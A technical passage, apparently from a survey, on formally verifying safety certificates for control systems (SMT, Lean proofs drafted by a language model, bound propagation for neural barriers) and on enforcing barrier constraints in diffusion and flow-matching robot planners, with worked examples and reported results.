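When a solver cannot decide whether a condition holds, a person or a language model may still be able to write a proof. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a certificate, and a controller if the system needs one. SMT solvers check most of the conditions. For the rest, a language model writes a proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step and rejects any proof with a gap. The model cannot change the statement it has to prove.

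One of their examples is the system

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₁,  ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂,

where neither input may exceed 1 in size. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model proposed h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² and the controller uᵢ = −xᵢ/(1 + xᵢ²).

The solvers confirmed that the controller respects the input limits and that the set h ≥ 0 contains every starting state and no failure state. They did not verify the remaining condition, that ḣ > 0 on the unit circle, where h = 0. This condition contains a cosine, which Z3 does not support. dReal requires a finite range for every variable, which this problem doesn't specify, and a third solver timed out after 30 seconds.

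The language model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded. It writes

ḣ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + qx₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²,  with q = −1.4 + 0.2x₁².

On the circle, x₁² and x₂² are both at most 1, so the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The third term is at least −0.7 and the last is never negative, so ḣ ≥ 0.3.

The full method solved 81 of 105 stability and safety problems. Of the 81 certificates, SMT solvers alone could verify 59 and Lean alone could verify 64. The solvers did best on polynomial systems, where they verified all 41 certificates in an average of 1.65 seconds each. Lean verified 30 of these in an average of about eight and a half minutes each. Of the 40 certificates for other systems, Lean verified 34 and the solvers verified 18.

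### Bounds for neural networks

A neural network can represent barrier functions that a low-degree polynomial cannot, but its exact formula is usually too complicated for an SMT solver. Bound propagation replaces each nonlinear part of the formula with straight lines above and below it, then combines the lines into bounds on the whole function.

For example, many networks use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Suppose we want to prove that

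F(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − x + 0.1

is positive for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Since ReLU(x) ≥ 0, F(x) is at least −x + 0.1. This bound falls to −0.9 at x = 1, so it proves nothing. We can now split the interval at zero. On the left half ReLU(x) = 0, so F(x) = −x + 0.1, and on the right half ReLU(x) = x, so F(x) = x + 0.1. Both are at least 0.1, which completes the proof. A better choice of line can avoid the split: ReLU(x) ≥ x/2 gives F(x) ≥ 0.1 on the whole interval.

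*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used program that automates these steps. The program first searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds on the whole region, and splits the region wherever the bounds are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The program reports that the property is verified or falsified, or that the result is unknown if it runs out of time.

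The program accepts only box-shaped regions, but the safe set usually has a curved boundary. The engineer therefore asks the program to prove that at every state in the box, either h(x) < 0 or the barrier inequality holds.

In a November 2025 paper, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extended the approach to CBFs. The difficulty is that ḣ contains the gradient of the network multiplied by the dynamics. Their method divides the state space into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and treats each one as follows:

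1. It computes linear bounds on the network and its gradient. The gradient is a product of terms from successive layers, so the method needs bounds on products. If x ≥ a and y ≥ b, then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, which gives the linear bound xy ≥ bx + ay − ab.
2. It approximates the dynamics by a linear function and bounds the error.
3. It takes the best input from the limits of the allowed range and combines everything into a linear lower bound on ḣ + α(h).
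4. It evaluates this bound at the corners. A linear function is lowest at a corner of the triangle, so if the bound is non-negative at every corner, the inequality holds throughout.
5. If the bound is negative somewhere, it uses upper bounds to look for a definite violation. If it finds none, it splits the longest edge and tries again.

Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on six systems with two to four state variables, including a drone avoiding an obstacle and a cart balancing a pole. They used one consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. The method proved every network valid. Each row of the table is one system:

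| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time (seconds) | Time with dReal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | not applicable |

The method was more than 300 times faster than dReal in the two cases that both methods completed. But the number of regions needed for networks of the same size ranged from about 1,400 to 3 million. Most splits occurred where h or the barrier inequality was close to zero.

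### Kinks in a ReLU network

The networks in that test used the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. A ReLU network is linear in each of many flat-sided regions, because each neuron is either on or off throughout a region. The gradient can jump where two regions meet, so the smooth version of Nagumo's theorem does not apply. Some earlier methods assigned each neuron a slope of 0 or 1 at the point where it switches on or off and used the smooth theorem anyway.

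Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, also published in November 2025, point out that this is not rigorous. They prove an exact condition for systems with a fixed controller. In each region that the boundary h = 0 passes through, h has the form w · x + b. The set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when, in every such region,

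w · F(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point, including those on the region's edges.

At a kink, the velocity must therefore pass the test for every region that meets there and contains a piece of the boundary. At the corner of the square pillar, this forbids the velocity (1, −1), even though it leads away from the pillar. The velocity under a fixed controller changes continuously, so if it were (1, −1) at the corner, it would be almost the same on the top side just before the corner. A robot there would move into the pillar, so the set would not be invariant.

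The condition also reduces computation. An earlier exact method had to consider every combination of regions that meet at a point, up to 2ⁿ − 1 for n regions. The new method considers each region once. The algorithm finds one region on the boundary by repeatedly halving a line segment between a starting state and a failure state. It then follows the boundary from region to region, looking in each for the lowest value of w · F(x). A negative value refutes the certificate. If the search finds none, an SMT solver tries to prove that none exists. Linear systems don't need this last step because the search is exact for them.

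Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates for systems with two, three, four and six state variables. Their new method proved 17 correct and refuted 7. The earlier method proved five correct, all for the two-variable system, and was inconclusive or ran out of memory on the rest. Both methods finished in 18 cases, and the new one was 1.3 to 30 times faster in 17 of them.

The number of regions still limits the method. A certificate with one layer of 32 neurons had 48 regions on its boundary in the two-variable system. In the six-variable system, a certificate with two layers of only 12 neurons had 7,728 regions, and the algorithm took about 8,000 times as long.

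### Proofs, refutations and samples

A counterexample refutes the proposed function, but the system may still be safe. In the example with ẋ = −x, the function x² − 5 is not a certificate because it is negative at the failure state x = 2, but x² − 2 proves that the system is safe. For a CBF, a steeper α may remove a violation inside the set, but it cannot remove one on the boundary.

A timeout or a "δ-sat" answer does not show whether the barrier function is valid. More computing time may not help, because some valid barrier functions satisfy the condition with no margin. For example, on the curved edge of the cart's viability kernel, the best input gives exactly ḣ = 0. If the program's lower bound on ḣ is even slightly too low there, the bound is negative, and the program can keep splitting regions forever. A smaller safe set is often easier to verify because it can leave some margin.

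Some published methods count results of this kind as successes, or relax the conditions in other ways, such as ignoring states near the origin. Cao and colleagues rechecked 19 certificates that earlier methods had accepted under their own rules, and only 11 passed under the exact conditions. Of the other eight, four had only a "δ-sat" result and four failed a stricter sum-of-squares check.

Testing a condition at random states is a quick way to reject bad candidates, but passing the test does not prove that the condition holds at states that were not sampled. If violations fill one part in 100,000 of the region, 10,000 random samples will miss them about 90 per cent of the time. When none of the 10,000 samples violates the condition, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that at most 0.03 per cent of the region violates it.

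Checking the function at sample points can prove that it is positive throughout a region if we know how fast it can change. Suppose it changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and every point of the region is within 0.01 of a sample. If the function is above 0.1 at every sample, it is positive everywhere in the region. A regular grid this dense needs about 80,000 samples to cover a square with sides of 4, and about 10¹⁶ to cover a six-dimensional cube with the same sides.

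### What a finished proof covers

A proof covers every state in the region the computer checked, for the dynamics and input limits in the model. All three have to match the real system. If the cart's motor can deliver only 0.9 instead of 1, the cart needs 2.2 units to stop from (2, −2) and hits the wall, although the proof for |u| ≤ 1 is still correct. If the proof covers only speeds up to 3, the engineer also has to show that the cart never goes faster. Otherwise the state can leave the checked region without crossing the boundary h = 0.

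A proof with a margin can still hold when the model of the dynamics is slightly wrong. In the Lean example, ḣ is at least 0.3 on the unit circle, where the gradient of h has length 2. An error in the velocity changes ḣ by at most twice the size of the error, so the set stays invariant if the error is always below 0.15. The proof then depends on that bound, which has to come from measurements or knowledge of the machine. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, most methods for neural certificates assume the dynamics are fully known.

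The proof also assumes that the controller receives the true state and computes the intended input on time. A faulty sensor violates the first assumption, and a sign error in the code or a slow processor violates the second. The proof about h does not cover the software, which engineers can verify separately.

Finally, the failure set may be wrong. If p is the position of the cart's centre and the cart is 0.4 units long, its front hits the wall at p = 0.2. A valid proof that p never becomes negative therefore does not rule out a crash.

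## How can safety be built into a trajectory while it is being generated?

A safety filter corrects one input at a time while the system runs. A generative planner produces a whole trajectory before the robot moves, so a designer can also impose the safety condition on the trajectory itself. These planners learn from demonstrations, but their training does not guarantee safety. A planner can imitate its demonstrations well and still plan a path through an obstacle, especially one that was absent when the demonstrations were recorded.

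### From noise to waypoints

A generative planner represents a trajectory as a list of waypoints, the robot's planned states at evenly spaced times. A typical list for a robot crossing a maze has 384 waypoints.

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to demonstrations. To generate a trajectory, it starts with waypoints that are pure noise and removes a little of it at each of perhaps 256 steps.

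Flow matching replaces these steps with a differential equation. During training, the designers pair a list of random waypoints, τ₀, with a demonstration, τ₁, and join the two by a straight line:

τ_t = (1 − t)τ₀ + tτ₁,  0 ≤ t ≤ 1.

The velocity along this line is τ₁ − τ₀, which equals (τ₁ − τ_t)/(1 − t), the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. A neural network v learns to predict the velocity from τ_t and t. Many lines can pass through the same point, so the network learns the average of their velocities. To generate a trajectory, the planner starts from new noise and follows v from t = 0 to t = 1.

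The variable t is sampling time, which is unrelated to the physical time at which the robot should reach each waypoint. Waypoint 200 has a value at every sampling time, but the robot is meant to go only to the final one. The methods below differ mainly in the sampling times at which they impose the constraint.

### Penalties and averages

Guidance pushes each sampling step towards a lower penalty, where the penalty is high for unsafe trajectories. Like the penalties in reinforcement learning, it only trades safety off against another objective, here the trajectory's likelihood under the model. Suppose the model alone would draw a coordinate x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the constraint is x ≥ 1. A penalty of (k/2)(1 − x)² for x < 1 moves the most likely value to k/(1 + k). This is 0.9 for k = 9, and it stays below 1, and therefore unsafe, for every finite k.

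*DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) tested guidance in a maze with added obstacles, where it raised the share of collision-free runs from 0 to only 4 per cent. With a robot arm that had to avoid pillars and other obstacles, guidance raised the share from 6 to 88 per cent.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, adjust the weight of the penalty during sampling. They look for the distribution q of trajectories that is closest to the learned distribution p and satisfies a constraint on average:

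minimise KL(q‖p)  subject to  E_q[g(τ)] ≤ 0.

Here KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and g is positive for unsafe trajectories. The primal-dual method gives the penalty a weight λ, which rises while the average of g is positive. A second version adds a squared penalty.

They prove that the primal-dual method converges to a local optimum as the number of sampling steps goes to infinity. But even an exact solution can include unsafe trajectories. If half the trajectories have g = 1 and half have g = −1, the average is zero even though half of them are unsafe. Zhang and colleagues point out that using max(g, 0) instead of g prevents this, because a quantity that is never negative averages zero only if it is almost always zero. However, their suggested smooth approximation of max(g, 0) is slightly negative for safe trajectories, so these can again offset unsafe ones.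 They acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that every sample is safe.

In practice the violations were small. In the larger of two mazes, the total violation per trajectory fell from 12.4 without constraints to 0.07 with the primal-dual method and 0.03 with the squared penalty. The time per sampling step rose from 2.2 milliseconds to just under 3 milliseconds.

### Projection

Projection replaces the sample with the nearest allowed trajectory after every sampling step. The final trajectory satisfies the constraint if the solver finds an allowed trajectory at the last step. Obstacles usually make the allowed set non-convex, so the solver may fail or return a trajectory that is not the nearest.

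In Zhang and colleagues' maze, projection left no violations and took 8.3 milliseconds per step. Projection can distort the distribution, though. When they used it to sample points outside a circle, most of the points ended up on the circle.

### A barrier condition at every sampling step

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the sampling process as a control system. Let b be a function that is non-negative exactly where a waypoint x is allowed. The waypoint's dynamics in sampling time are ẋ = u, where the planner can choose any velocity u. This is the easiest case for a control barrier function, because some u satisfies the barrier condition wherever the gradient of b is not zero. A quadratic program picks the velocity that satisfies this condition and is closest to the model's own.

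Because sampling starts from noise, many waypoints begin inside obstacles. Under the usual condition, ḃ ≥ −εb, a waypoint with negative b may approach zero without ever reaching it. Xiao and colleagues therefore aim for a slightly higher value, γ:

∇b(x) · u + ε(b(x) − γ) ≥ 0.

After N units of sampling time, the shortfall γ − b is at most e^(−εN) times its initial value. The waypoint is therefore safe at the end if γ ≥ (γ − b₀)e^(−εN), where b₀ is the initial value of b. For b₀ = −1 and εN = 3, γ = 0.053 is enough.

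*Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the correction stronger as sampling proceeds. For a waypoint inside an obstacle, its planner, SafeFlow, requires ḃ ≥ −φ(t)b, where φ grows without limit as t approaches 1. With φ = 2/(1 − t), a waypoint that starts at b = −1 satisfies b ≥ −(1 − t)², so it leaves the obstacle by the end of sampling.

SafeFlow's safety theorem is partly circular, because its definition of a valid barrier function already requires the final trajectory to be safe. That requirement is unnecessary if the sampler follows the differential equation exactly, because the growth of φ is then enough to guarantee safety. In 1,000 trials each on a planar navigation task and a robot arm task, all of SafeFlow's trajectories avoided the obstacles, compared with 11 and 14 per cent respectively for the same model without constraints. In the navigation task, the time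 per trajectory rose from 0.26 to 0.38 seconds.

Real samplers take a limited number of steps, so they have the same problem as a digital controller that holds its input between measurements. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026), which extends the approach to several robots, derives a maximum step size, but its inequality still lets b fall by an amount proportional to the square of the step. For example, a waypoint on the wall of a round room that steps along the tangent ends up slightly outside, however short the step. A proof for discrete steps therefore also needs a margin.

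### Why waypoints get stuck

Applying a safety constraint to an unfinished trajectory can keep a waypoint from reaching its intended position. Suppose a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (0, 0), and the finished path should pass above it through a waypoint at (0, 1.5). During sampling, that waypoint starts at (0, −2), below the disc. Without a constraint, it would move straight up through the disc to (0, 1.5), which is harmless because the robot follows only the finished path. With a barrier condition at every sampling step, the waypoint stops at the disc's lower edge, (0, −1), just as the robot with a goal behind a disc did.

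If the next waypoint starts above the disc, it reaches its proper place near (0, 1.5). The two waypoints are then 2.5 units apart, although the robot should pass them in quick succession. A waypoint that starts slightly to one side can slide around the disc, as the robot can, but sampling may end before it gets there.

Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. They define it as a waypoint on the boundary (b = 0) that is further than some threshold from the previous waypoint. To reduce the problem, they propose two variants of SafeDiffuser that start with a weak constraint and tighten it during sampling. One lets the quadratic program violate the condition early on, and the other gradually raises the required value of b.

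The constraint can also affect waypoints that were never near an obstacle. The network updates all waypoints together, so moving one changes the network's input and therefore its next prediction for the others. The network may never have seen such inputs in training. Yang, Jang and Han (2025) compared paths generated with and without the constraint in *SafeFlowMatcher* and found that SafeDiffuser changed the paths considerably even where the unconstrained path was already safe.

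Correcting the waypoints during sampling also takes time. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner with H waypoints and K sampling steps has to solve H × K small optimisation problems. With 384 waypoints and 256 steps, a single plan requires solving about 98,000 of them.

Streaming planners avoid the mismatch by making sampling time the same as physical time, so the robot carries out each step as the model generates it. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constraining Streaming Flow Models for Adapting Learned Robot Trajectory Distributions*, reshape the learned velocity near obstacles in such a planner, slowing motion towards an obstacle more than motion along it. In a simulated block-pushing task, their method succeeded in 81 per cent of runs, compared with 78 per cent for a CBF filter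 and 48 per cent for projection. It does not guarantee safety, because dividing the speed towards an obstacle by ten, for example, only delays a collision.

### Constraining only the finished trajectory

DiRecT, the method of Giaretta and colleagues, leaves the noisy samples free and constrains a prediction of the finished trajectory. Each sampling step works as follows:

1. The diffusion model removes some noise as usual.
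2. From the result, the model predicts the finished trajectory.
3. An optimiser finds the allowed trajectory closest to this prediction, or one that also has a low cost.
4. The planner shifts the noisy sample by a times the difference between the two, where a is the share of the finished trajectory in the sample at that stage.

Since a is close to 0 at the start and 1 at the end, early corrections move the sample only slightly. If the predicted coordinate is 0.2 and the constraint requires at least 1, the correction is 0.8. The sample moves by 0.08 when a = 0.1 and by 0.8 at the end.

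The planner returns the optimiser's last solution, so the trajectory satisfies the constraint if the last optimisation problem has a solution and the optimiser finds it. Projecting an ordinary sample once at the end would give the same guarantee, but making corrections earlier lets the model adapt the rest of the trajectory to them. In tests with up to 20 robots, DiRecT produced safe trajectories more often than a planner that projected only at the end.

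In two versions of the maze, the robot's actual motion, not just its plan, was collision-free in 97 and 94 per cent of runs with DiRecT, compared with 22 and 78 per cent for projection at every step. In the robot arm task, all 100 runs were safe and reached the target. Each plan took 0.7 seconds for the arm, but 18 and 98 seconds for the mazes, compared with 0.3 seconds without constraints.

### SafeFlowMatcher

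SafeFlowMatcher first generates a path and then makes it safe. In the prediction phase, the planner starts from noise and follows the learned velocity v without constraints, usually in a single large step. The resulting path is rough and may cross obstacles, but neighbouring waypoints are already close together.

In the correction phase, sampling time starts again at 0, this time from the predicted path. Before any safety correction, the velocity is

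c(1 − t)v_t(τ), where c is a positive constant.

The learned velocity is the remaining distance, τ̂ − τ, divided by 1 − t, where τ̂ is the network's current estimate of the finished path. The factor 1 − t cancels this division and leaves c(τ̂ − τ). If τ̂ stayed fixed, the error would shrink to e^(−c) of its initial size during the correction, a reduction of 86 per cent for c = 2. Without the factor 1 − t, small errors in the estimate would be greatly amplified near t = 1, and in Yang and colleagues' tests without it, parts of the path drifted away.

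For each waypoint separately, a quadratic program then finds the nearest velocity u that satisfies

∇b(x) · u + ε sgn(b(x) − δ)|b(x) − δ|^ρ + wr ≥ 0.

The margin δ is the value of b that the waypoint should reach, and sgn is 1, 0 or −1 according to the sign of its argument. The constants ε > 0 and 0 < ρ < 1 set the strength of the correction. The slack variable r ≥ 0 allows the constraint to be violated at a penalty. The weight w on r falls to zero at sampling time t_w, and from then on the constraint is strict.

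To see how long a waypoint can remain unsafe, let V = δ − b be its shortfall. After t_w, as long as V is positive, the inequality gives V̇ ≤ −εV^ρ. By the chain rule,

d(V^(1−ρ))/dt = (1 − ρ)V^(−ρ)V̇ ≤ −ε(1 − ρ).

The quantity V^(1−ρ) therefore falls at least at a constant rate and reaches zero in finite time. If b_w is the waypoint's value at t_w, it reaches the margin no later than

t_w + (δ − b_w)^(1−ρ) / (ε(1 − ρ)).

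For example, let b_w = −0.16, δ = 0.09, ρ = 0.5, ε = 2 and t_w = 0.3. The shortfall δ − b_w is 0.25, and its square root is 0.5. Since ε(1 − ρ) = 1, the waypoint reaches the margin within 0.5 units of sampling time, by t = 0.8. In the slowest case V = (0.8 − t)², so the waypoint leaves the obstacle at t = 0.5 and reaches the margin at t = 0.8.

The result is useful only if the bound is at most 1, the time when sampling ends. If the strict constraint in this example began at t = 0.6, the bound would be 1.1 and would not guarantee that the waypoint reaches the margin by then.

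The same problem affects Yang and colleagues' main maze experiment, which used δ = 0.01, ε = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 and t_w = 0.99. For a waypoint on the edge of an obstacle at t_w, the shortfall is 0.01, and the bound allows another 0.01^0.1/0.05 ≈ 12.6 units of sampling time, but only 0.01 remains. With these settings, the bound in effect covers only waypoints that have already reached the margin by t_w, and the safety of the others is shown only by experiment.

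Of 30 combinations of ε and ρ, 28 produced no violations in 100 runs each. The two exceptions had the smallest ε, 0.25, with ρ = 0.7 and 0.9. Very strong corrections caused local traps, which appeared in half of the paths with ε = 10 and ρ = 0.1.

The main comparison used a maze with two obstacles and 100 runs per method. Here a local trap is any large gap between neighbouring waypoints, even away from an obstacle. A higher score means the robot reached its goal earlier.

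| Method | Lowest value of b | Paths with local traps | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no constraint | −0.825 | 0% | 1.57 |
| SafeDiffuser, strict from the start | 0.010 | 100% | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, violations allowed early on | 0.010 | 72% | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, rising threshold | −0.003 | 69% | 1.51 |
| Flow matching, strict from the start | 0.010 | 100% | 1.14 |
| Flow matching, violations allowed early on | 0.010 | 12% | 1.40 |
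| SafeFlowMatcher, strict from the start of correction | 0.010 | 2% | 1.62 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 0% | 1.63 |

The prediction phase accounts for most of the improvement. With a strict constraint throughout, it reduced the share of flow-matching paths with traps from 100 to 2 per cent. But one prediction step is not always enough. In a block-stacking task, planning failed with one step and succeeded with 600.

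With 256 correction steps, SafeFlowMatcher took 1.2 seconds per path, the same as SafeDiffuser, so its speed advantage came only from needing fewer steps. With 16 correction steps, it took 0.08 seconds and still had no traps. With 4, it took 0.02 seconds, but 17 per cent of the paths had traps, mostly small oscillations near an obstacle that did not stop the path from reaching the goal.

Zhang and colleagues also found no violations in SafeDiffuser's planned paths, but Dai and colleagues found that only 5 to 16 per cent of its trajectories avoided the obstacles in their navigation task. All these researchers compared SafeDiffuser with their own methods, on different tasks and with their own settings, so their results are weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

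### What the proofs cover

When their assumptions hold, the proofs for projection, barrier conditions and DiRecT show that every waypoint of the finished plan satisfies the constraint. The robot also has to travel between the waypoints. For a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1 with b = ‖x‖² − 1, suppose two neighbouring waypoints have b ≥ δ and are at most d apart. On the straight line between them, b can fall as low as

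δ − d²/4.

A margin of 0.01 therefore covers gaps of up to 0.2 between waypoints, but a barrier condition on individual waypoints does not limit the gap between them. In the example of the stuck waypoint, both waypoints are outside the disc, but the line between them passes almost through its centre.

The vehicle may also be unable to follow the plan. Suppose a planner gives the cart the positions 6, 3, 0 and 0, one second apart. Every waypoint and every position in between satisfies p ≥ 0. But the plan requires the cart to stop almost instantly from a speed of about 3, and stopping from that speed takes 4.5 units of distance at full braking. Including the velocity in each waypoint and using b = p − v²/2 would ensure that each waypoint lies in the viability kernel, but the plan could still jump from (6, −3) to (6, 0) in one second, which no allowed input can achieve.

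Xiao and colleagues leave the motion between waypoints to a lower-level controller with its own CBFs. Giaretta and colleagues add a linear model of the dynamics, fitted to the training data, as a constraint on the plan. This makes the plan easier to follow, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is.

Zhang and colleagues apply the discrete-time CBF condition to successive waypoints, so that b may fall by at most a fixed fraction from one to the next. A second neural network then finds the input that should take the robot to the next waypoint. They assume the inputs have no limits. If b = p and b may fall by at most half at each step, the condition rules out the cart's move from 3 to 0 but allows the positions 6, 3 and 1.5. To follow these positions, the cart would have to slow from an average speed of 3 in the first second to 1.5 in the next. This takes a deceleration of about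 1.5, but the motor can provide only 1.

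## Does a safe plan stay safe when it is carried out?

A robot can enter the failure set even when it follows a plan that avoids the set at every waypoint. Plan-level safety concerns the planned trajectory, while execution-level safety concerns the one the system follows.

Suppose the cart is at (3, −2) and the plan is to coast for half a second and then brake fully for two seconds, which would stop it exactly at the wall. If its true speed is 2.1 instead of 2, the same inputs take it 0.25 beyond the wall. A filter that measures the true speed would start braking after 0.38 seconds, and the cart would stop in time.

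A designer can therefore impose the constraint in two places:

| | On the generated trajectory | On each executed input |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint applies to | planned waypoints | the input the robot is about to apply |
| Time | sampling time, before the robot moves | physical time, at every control step |
| Feedback | none until the next plan | the latest measured state |
| Optimisations for H waypoints and K sampling steps | up to H × K | H |
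| Main assumption | the robot stays close to the plan | a safe input exists at every step, and the model and measurements are accurate |

### SafeStreamingFlow

In October 2026, Jang and colleagues compared the two approaches using a streaming planner called SafeStreamingFlow. Each of its sampling steps produces one step of the robot's motion:

1. A neural network predicts where the robot should be one step later, given its position, the time, the start and the goal. A second network predicts the velocity it should have there.
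2. A tracking controller computes an input from the differences between the predicted and present position and velocity.
3. A safety filter replaces this input with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition.
4. The robot applies the input, and its measured state is the starting point for the next step.

In open-loop mode, the planner uses the model's prediction in place of the measurement, which gives a complete plan before the robot moves.

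In most of the experiments, the barrier function h depends only on position, which the input affects only after two time steps. The filter therefore uses a high-order CBF in discrete time. If hₖ is the value of h at step k, it requires

mₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − a₂)mₖ,  where mₖ = hₖ₊₁ − (1 − a₁)hₖ,

and a₁ and a₂ are constants between 0 and 1. If h and m start non-negative, the condition keeps m non-negative, and this in turn keeps h non-negative.

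When a planner works one step at a time, a network that is given the robot's velocity can predict the next position almost perfectly by extrapolating from that velocity, so it doesn't learn to head for the goal. In the largest of three mazes, a robot using such a network reached the goal in 5.8 per cent of closed-loop runs. Removing the velocity from the inputs of the network that predicts the position raised this to 89.7 per cent.

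### Safe plans, unsafe hops

The clearest test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards without raising its torso above 1.5 metres. Every planner made a new plan from the current state before each action, so all of them had feedback. A score of 100 matches an expert controller, and 0 matches random actions. Jang and colleagues ran each method 100 times:

| Planner | Runs with a violation | Score | Score without constraint | Milliseconds per action |
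|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | 85% | 16.6 | 71.2 | 1,012 |
| Flow matching, barrier condition at every sampling step | 60% | 25.6 | 56.5 | 818 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 99% | 13.5 | 59.4 | 830 |
| SafeStreamingFlow | 0% | 51.4 | 57.4 | 7 |

Every plan from the first three methods satisfied the barrier at every waypoint. (The paper's text gives these methods' violation rates as 46 to 85 per cent, which does not match its results table.) Frequent replanning did not help, because nothing in these methods ensures that the robot's joints can produce the planned motion. For example, a plan can keep the torso at 1.4 metres while the real torso is already rising too fast.

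SafeStreamingFlow's filter uses a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics to calculate how each input would change the barrier function. The other planners did not use this information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the constraint is applied. The filter had to solve its optimisation problem at only 0.42 per cent of steps, or about four times in a full run of 1,000. Jang and colleagues do not report how often the unfiltered planner broke the height limit, so it is unclear how many violations the filter prevented.

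The 0 per cent is also an experimental result, not a proof. The barrier function is

h = 1.5 − z − 0.08ż − 0.01,

where z is the torso's height in metres. It leaves more room below the limit when the torso is rising faster. At 2 metres per second, it leaves 17 centimetres. But a body thrown upwards at that speed rises another 20 centimetres, and a hopping robot has little control over its height while it is in the air. The function is therefore only a candidate unless someone shows that the robot never rises that fast.

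### Warehouse, racing and mazes

In a simulated warehouse, a wheeled robot had to travel between 100 pairs of points without entering two circular zones. With the three planners that constrain whole trajectories, the robot entered a zone in 11 to 19 per cent of runs and reached the goal safely in 34 to 38 per cent. With SafeStreamingFlow, it reached the goal safely in 51 per cent of runs in both modes. It entered a zone in 7 per cent of runs in open-loop mode and in 1 per cent with feedback. The one violation with feedback happened after the end of the plan, while the tracking controller was still driving the robot towards its goal.

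The filter did not make the planner less useful here. Without it, the closed-loop planner reached the goal in 54 per cent of runs, but did so safely in only 41 per cent. Two classical path planners that search a map of the warehouse had no violations, and one, RRT*, reached the goal more often, in 56 per cent of runs.

A safe plan can fail when it is carried out without feedback. Jang and colleagues simulated a car racing on two tracks, in open-loop mode only. On the Budapest track, every filtered plan was safe, but the car still violated the constraint in 20 per cent of runs, down from 97 per cent without the filter. The plans cleared the obstacle by 6 to 12 centimetres, while the car strayed from them by about 17 centimetres. The filter also left the drift term out of the barrier condition because that term dominates at racing speed, so the invariance theorem does not cover these runs.

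On the Catalunya track there were no violations with or without the filter, so this result is no evidence that the filter prevents them. SafeDiffuser and the constrained flow-matching planner had no violations there either, but neither they nor SafeFlowMatcher ever reached the goal. Their waypoints were scattered instead of following the road.

In the largest maze, SafeDiffuser reached the goal in 69 per cent of runs but did so safely in only 13 per cent. SafeStreamingFlow with feedback reached it safely in 88 per cent, about the same as the classical planners. In every task except Hopper, the trajectory-level planners had to follow one plan to the end because they had learned only complete trips of fixed length, so part of their disadvantage in those tasks comes from the lack of feedback.

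Jang and colleagues do not prove recursive feasibility, so having a safe input now does not guarantee having one later. In the largest maze, the solver failed at about one step in 800, and a few closed-loop runs violated the barrier. The engineer also has to choose the barrier functions and their gains in advance. All the tests were in simulation.

### From H × K optimisations to H

In the largest maze, SafeStreamingFlow needs at most 384 optimisations, one for each step the robot takes. Correcting every waypoint at every sampling step would need about 98,000.

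The number of optimisations fell by a factor of 256, but the time spent on them fell only by a factor of 5.4, from about 9.1 to 1.7 seconds. This is because the other planners can solve many of their problems in parallel, while SafeStreamingFlow has to finish each step before it starts the next. For the same reason, the time spent on neural networks rose from 1.0 to 1.8 seconds. The total for a whole trajectory fell from 10.1 to 3.5 seconds. The robot can also act after the first step, which takes about 9 milliseconds, instead of waiting for the complete plan.

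### What a one-step filter misses

Filters are often criticized for looking only one step ahead. With a valid CBF, this is enough to keep the system safe but not to do the task well, because the safe input closest to the intended one may lead to a long detour or a dead end later.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, tested the difference on a simulated robot arm. A vision-language-action model controlled the arm, turning camera images and a written instruction into ten actions at a time. After each of its ten sampling steps, their method predicts the gripper's path. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the method finds the smallest change to the ten actions that satisfies a discrete-time CBF condition all along it. The model then continues from the corrected actions. They compared this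 with AEGIS, a filter that corrects only the next action:

| | No safety method | AEGIS | Correction during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 19% | 78% | 83% |
| Tasks completed | 51% | 68% | 82% |
| Long tasks completed | 36% | 44% | 77% |

The advantage was much larger for task completion than for safety. Neither method came close to guaranteeing safety. English and colleagues constrain only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something, and they take the obstacles' positions from the simulator. In one set of runs, AEGIS avoided collisions 78 per cent of the time and their method only 46 per cent.

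### Filters that stall

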